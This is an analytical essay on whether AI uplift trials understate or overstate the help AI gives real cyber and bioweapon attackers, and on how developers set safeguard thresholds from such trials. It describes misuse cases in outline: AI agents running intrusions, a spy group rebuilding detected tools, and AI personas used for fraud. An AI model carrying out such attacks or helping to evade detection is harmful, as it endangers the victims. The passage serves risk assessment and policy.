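Total harm can rise even if AI makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a group attacks 50 companies a month and breaks into 10% of them, or 5. With AI it attacks 500, takes less care over each, and breaks into 6%, or 30. The uplift per attempt is minus 4 percentage points, but the number of victims has risen sixfold. Easier attempts might also attract new attackers, who would add to that number.

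The NCSC's evidence does not establish that attacks in general have risen this much. If criminals who would have attacked anyway start using AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even though the total stays the same. Earlier in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, still expected a steep rise in incidents, because attackers can now exploit long-neglected weaknesses at a much larger scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups more than their goals.

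The judgement that nothing is new may not last. It applied to attackers who were mostly using cheap or resold models, and within about a week the agency published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### How much work attackers hand over

In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. In November 2025 the company had documented this approach in one campaign, which it suspected was state-sponsored. By September 2026 it had found the approach in every class of attacker it investigated. In one intrusion by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, AI agents did nearly all the work.

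A fraud case shows most plainly how AI can replace labour. A company in China advertised its dating apps as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If a paid worker could write 1,000 messages a day, the company would have needed about 170 workers to send that many. It still hired people for live video calls, which Claude could not make.

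Anthropic also claims that AI lets attackers do things they couldn't do before. It describes a politically motivated hacker and several individuals seeking profit who ran campaigns against many victims, and argues that a year earlier each campaign would have required many skilled operators. This fits the NCSC's view that the methods are old, because a method familiar to professionals can be new to the person using it. AI mostly saves money for an established gang, but it gives a lone attacker a substitute for a team they could never have recruited.

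For some skilled attackers, saving time can also change the result. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to monitor whether security products had detected its tools, and to rebuild them when they had. AI saves effort on work that spies used to do by hand, but it can also shorten the time they go without a working tool. Suppose a tool works for 20 days before defenders detect it and takes another 20 days to rebuild. The group then has a working tool half the time. If AI cuts the rebuilding to one day, the group has one about 95% of the time.

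Defenders impose a deadline on attackers whenever they repair a weakness or discover an intruder. The effort model left out these deadlines because it assumed that a determined attacker can always work longer. A short trial may therefore be fairly realistic for attacks that defenders can cut short, depending on how close its time limit is to the one defenders would set. In such attacks, a patient attacker could not match the gain from AI's speed by taking more time.

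### What the reports leave out

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Investigators have no control group, so they must make an informed guess about what the same attacker would have done without AI. One such guess is that a campaign would have needed many skilled people.

Companies also see only the misuse they detect, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Both facts can make heavy reliance on AI look typical. Suppose 10 of 100 attackers hand nearly all their work to a model and 90 ask it occasional questions. If the company catches half of the first group and 5% of the second, heavy users make up about 53% of the attackers it catches but only 10% of all attackers.

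Careless attackers are probably also more likely to be detected. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates exposed parts of the infrastructure behind the operation, and Anthropic observes that sophisticated users of biology models can hide their purpose behind plausible research. People who run open models on their own computers don't appear in any company's records, though the NCSC names such models as one cause of the recent rise. A company reporting on its own product also has mixed incentives, because it can use a dramatic case to advertise the model's power and its investigators' skill, but would be embarrassed by evidence that the model had made an attack possible.

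These gaps make the reports unsuitable for estimating average uplift, but they are good evidence of what attackers delegate to AI. One well-documented case is enough to show that an attacker has handed nearly all the work of an intrusion to AI.

### Attackers who give up easily

The substitution argument relies on attackers persisting for years, as Aum's leaders did. Many cybercriminals behave differently. Anthropic describes opportunists who scan large parts of the internet for weak systems and take whatever they find. They may want money badly but have no reason to spend a month on one company when the next may be easier to break into.

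Even if AI only saves time, it can let such people succeed where they would otherwise have failed. For example, a thief who abandons any target after two hours would not get into a company network that takes four hours to break into. If AI makes the thief 2.2 times as fast, as it did for novices who completed RAND's challenges, the job takes about 1 hour 50 minutes and the thief gets in. A determined attacker would have spent the full four hours and got in without AI.

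Opportunists are therefore the attackers who most resemble trial participants. They have limited patience, and many have moderate skills, so a gain that depends on the session being short may carry over to them reasonably well. The main difference is that a trial assigns everyone the same target, while opportunists look for one that suits their abilities. Choosing targets raises their success rate without AI, and may raise it more with AI, because a model can examine many more targets than a person can.

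The match is much worse for a group like Aum. Several of its senior members had scientific training comparable to that of participants in the expert trials, but they worked under a leader who killed dissenters, and they had to hide their work from the police for six years. No trial has reproduced those conditions. State espionage groups work under better conditions than trial participants, with experienced staff, their own tools and time to prepare. Their success rate without AI on the practice systems used in trials might be close to 100%.

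## How experts and safety decisions use trial results

Records of real attackers are too incomplete to show how much AI raises their chances of success, so forecasters and AI companies have to decide how much to infer from trials. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked specialists to make this judgment for the Active Site trial before and after they knew its results. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

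### Forecasts based on the Active Site trial

The institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast what share of novices in each arm would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the result.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
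| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know this kind of work best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. They expected many novices to succeed without AI, so their forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

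Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

A null result is almost uninformative as a lower bound, so the respondents who lowered their forecasts probably did not read the trial that way. They may have treated the result as an estimate that could be too high or too low. They may also have noticed that novices without AI did worse than expected.

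The institute then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a twofold increase.

This may seem to contradict the lower-bound reading. If attackers gain at least as much as volunteers, why wouldn't the risk rise at least fivefold? The answer is that outbreak risk includes people and events that the trial does not represent. "Human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and some attackers already have the skills that the trial tested. If a quarter of the risk rises fivefold and the rest is unchanged, the total doubles:

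0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2

The quarter is only an illustration, and other combinations also double the total.

| Share of the risk that AI affects | Increase in that share | Increase in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11-fold | 2-fold |
| 25% | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 100% | 2-fold | 2-fold |

The forecast therefore doesn't show whether respondents expected attackers to gain more or less than volunteers. Even the increase in the affected share doesn't isolate uplift, since it might include additional attempts, and success at the trial's tasks is only part of an attack.

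Other answers fit the idea that much of the risk does not depend on what the trial measures. When respondents learned the real results, they cut their forecasts of novices' ability to complete a full virus protocol by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. They also put outbreak risk at 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial succeeded. Both hypothetical forecasts are close to what we would expect if about a third of the risk rose in proportion to the trial's success rate and the rest stayed the same. But the forecasts are medians from respondents who disagreed widely, so they may not reflect how any one respondent reasoned.

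Respondents might also have taken a large gain for novices as a sign that AI had improved in general. Better models could help trained attackers too, so some of the increase they forecast may come from attackers unlike the volunteers.

An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts about model capabilities instead of a trial. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't compare the increases closely. But high test scores can come well before measurable uplift. METR notes that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in early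 2025, months before the Active Site trial found no significant gain on its core tasks.

### What people who run trials warn about

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed examined whether AI could help attackers.

The interviews do not establish whether using stand-ins for attackers makes measured uplift too high or too low. Paskov and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on how well the tasks and incentives imitate the behaviour that matters. A large prize makes volunteers more like attackers, but it also gives the control group more reason to cheat by using AI, which would usually shrink the measured uplift.

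One practitioner pointed out that researchers have to restrict an attack to a particular pathway to study it. If they find no uplift there, AI might still help with a pathway they did not study. A large uplift on one pathway is more informative, because it would remain even if AI did not help with others. It could still overstate how much AI helps attackers who have an easier pathway.

The same practitioner complained that people confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on the second. If practice increases the gain from AI, a trial today gives a lower bound on the later gain, however determined attackers are.

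Later uplift could also be smaller. Paskov and colleagues note that improvements in open models change the relevant comparison. If an attacker can soon get similar help from a free model, the tested model adds less, even if people have become much better at using it.

Readers often lack the information to judge such differences. One practitioner said developers' documentation may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak or poorly explained studies can create false confidence or lead to needless obligations. They recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

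### Adding safeguards and clearing a model

Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards if attackers would gain at least 15 percentage points from its model. If a trial finds a gain of 20 points and trial results are a lower bound, attackers gain at least 20, so the developer should add the safeguards. If the trial instead finds a gain of 5 points, attackers gain at least 5 but might gain 50, so the result does not justify releasing the model without safeguards.

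To clear the model, the developer needs an upper bound. The developer could take the top of the trial's confidence interval, add a margin for attackers who gain more than volunteers, and release the model only if the total is below 15 points. For the three core tasks in the Active Site trial, the top of the interval was 6.9 points, which would leave about 8 points for the margin.

That margin might be too small. In the effort model, attackers gained nearly 13 points more than participants on the hard task when AI doubled everyone's hours. For cell culture alone, the trial's interval extended up to 28.1 points, so the developer could not have cleared an AI model on that task even for people like the volunteers.

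Whether a developer can release a model before trial results arrive depends partly on whether it can reverse the release. One of the researchers who ran the Active Site trial, writing for METR, proposes running large trials about twice a year, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running. If a company controls access to its model, it can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer can't recall a model that anyone can download and keep, so before release it needs an upper bound on how much the model could help attackers, including what people will later learn to do with it.

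### How developers use trial results

In a 2025 trial, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped participants plan to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic said in the models' system card that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Plans written without AI scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for plans written with Sonnet 4 (1.7 times as high) and 63% for those written with Opus 4 (2.5 times).

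Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both below the line for acceptable risk. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need its stronger safeguards, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 did, because Opus 4 was too close to the line. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards and calls the decision precautionary. Adding safeguards when a result is close to the line gives some protection if the trial understates uplift.

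The ratio of 1.7 is weaker evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 than it appears, because Anthropic reported its averages with margins of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the true averages were 15% without AI and 45% with Sonnet 4, both within those margins, the uplift would be 3 times, which is above the threshold. Anthropic also had other evidence, including experts' judgement that Sonnet 4 would not help enough to increase harm significantly.

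Measuring uplift as a ratio also limits how high it can go. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the 5-times threshold. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if this means a gain of 80 points, no model could have reached that either, because the largest possible gain was 75 points. Attackers whose plans would score 40% without AI could at most multiply their score by 2.5, so a rule that accepts any uplift up to 2.8 times would accept every possible model for those attackers.

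Anthropic described written trials as much weaker than real attacks, which also require tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. It said it had kept a similar threshold to be conservative, and did not justify its thresholds by assuming that attackers gain more than participants. Anthropic therefore seems to consider the measured uplift more likely to be too high than too low, which is the opposite of the lower-bound reading.

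In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it gave the stronger safeguards to models at least as capable as Opus 4 and reserved the expensive acquisition trial for weaker models, to help decide whether they could keep the baseline safeguards. Clearing a model in this way requires an upper bound on how much it could help attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not easily translate test results into help for an attacker working on a project for months, partly because it did not know enough about attackers' skills.

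The same report gives a threshold for the trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote a virus protocol. Anthropic would rule out the higher level of concern if the protocols averaged at least 1.8 critical failures. The reported average was 5.6, which is 3.8 above the threshold. The later average with Mythos Preview was 4.3, which is 2.5 above it. If an attacker could repair three more failures than the participants with Mythos Preview, the attacker's protocol would fall below the threshold. The gap therefore allows for somewhat stronger attackers, but Anthropic doesn't present it as an estimate of how much stronger they might be.

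By September 2026, Anthropic had said that it might skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results were unlikely to change its assessment. It followed that approach with Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company ran automated tests without human participants, but still treated the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds and added matching safeguards. Anthropic therefore did not need a trial to decide whether to add safeguards.

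Anthropic also applied safeguards beyond those its thresholds required. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities. Sonnet 5.5 did not get these broader restrictions because Anthropic judged its abilities in this area to be similar to or below those of Opus 5. Any mistake about the danger from Opus 5 would therefore carry over to Sonnet 5.5.

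The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant attackers without meeting the new threshold. A large gain in a trial would therefore not be enough to show that a model had met it.

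The new wording has the advantage of naming an alternative source of help that a determined group might use, such as hiring a leading specialist. But a model could make an attack more likely without replacing a specialist, for instance by helping existing staff avoid mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

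OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published frameworks that tie safeguards to evaluation results. But in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although OpenAI had run its study of GPT-4 in 2024. A developer without a recent trial can still apply cautious thresholds to automated tests, but it has no measured human uplift to add a margin to.

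### From uplift to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues calculates expected harm partly from attackers' chance of success. If a trial's uplift is used in place of an estimate for attackers, the accuracy of the result depends partly on whether AI helps real attackers more or less than it helped the trial's participants.

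Anthropic makes a similar case in its February risk report, without relying on an uplift figure for its strongest models. It argues that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards make such sustained help hard to get. Anthropic says it would be less confident if a short session could provide a usable plan. It rated the remaining risk very low but not negligible and, as Mowshowitz points out, later changed that rating to "low".

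Errors about uplift affect decisions by changing the estimated risk of an attack. Suppose one group a year attempts the step that a trial measures, and the remaining steps together succeed once in 200 attempts. If AI raises success at the measured step by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a successful attack (0.20 ÷ 200 = 0.001). If attackers gain only 2 points at that step, AI adds 0.01 points.

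Suppose a successful attack would do as much economic damage as Covid-19, which reduced output by $13.8 trillion according to an International Monetary Fund estimate that Anthropic cites. The expected loss, not counting deaths, is then $13.8 billion a year if attackers gain 20 points and about $1.4 billion if they gain 2. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent all of the uplift but cost $3 billion a year in blocked research and other lost benefits.

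| Decision | Yearly cost if attackers gain 20 points | Yearly cost if attackers gain 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | $13.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Release with safeguards | $3 billion | $3 billion |

Leaving out safeguards costs an extra $10.8 billion if attackers gain 20 points, while adding them costs an extra $1.6 billion if attackers gain only 2 points. If these are the only possibilities, adding safeguards costs less on average whenever the probability of the larger gain exceeds about 13%. A developer whose trial found a 20-point gain could therefore be right to add safeguards even if it thinks attackers would probably gain less.

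The same table applies if the trial found a gain of only 2 points. The expected loss would then be at least $1.4 billion under the lower-bound reading. That isn't enough to make the decision, so the developer would have to judge whether there was more than a 13% chance that attackers gain ten times as much as the volunteers did.

Safeguards are harder to justify if they are expensive or work poorly. If they cost $10 billion a year, the probability of the larger gain would have to exceed about 69% to justify them. If they cost $3 billion but prevented only half of the uplift, it would have to exceed about 37%. Safeguards also prevent less of the uplift when attackers can switch to another model, even if nobody can get past the safeguards themselves.

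### The case for a cautious convention

These calculations support assuming, when deciding whether to add safeguards, that attackers gain at least as much from AI as trial participants do. This assumption is useful even if it is not the most accurate prediction, because underestimating attackers' gains can do far more harm than overestimating them. The researcher writing for METR says we do not yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

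Calling this a convention also makes it easier to see when it shouldn't apply. A company that wants to remove safeguards has to allow for attackers who gain much more than the volunteers did. But a government working out how many attacks AI has made possible needs its best estimate, and treating trial results as a minimum out of caution would bias the total. It might also lead planners to assume that AI has greatly improved the chances of states that hardly needed its help.

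Cautious assumptions can compound if people mistake them for findings. Suppose one analyst doubles a trial's uplift because attackers are more motivated, another doubles that figure to allow for practice with AI, and a third doubles it again for better models. The final figure is eight times the original, although each analyst may have thought it included only one cautious adjustment.

Excessive caution also does practical harm. In February 2026 Anthropic worried that extending its safeguards to everything relevant to novel weapons could seriously hold back beneficial life sciences research, and it was not sure the benefits would outweigh the harms. It has since restricted more of this research for ordinary users while giving vetted scientists wider access, which reduces the harm to research but doesn't remove it.

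A convention that often flags harmless models as dangerous may not last either. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour their thresholds even then, because that is the purpose of a commitment. A developer could reduce the temptation to ignore a threshold by stating in advance that, when deciding whether to add safeguards, it assumes attackers gain at least as much from AI as trial participants do. It could also state what evidence would make it drop that assumption. A trial in which the gain from AI clearly shrank when people had more time, larger prizes and human help would be such evidence for the tasks it covered.
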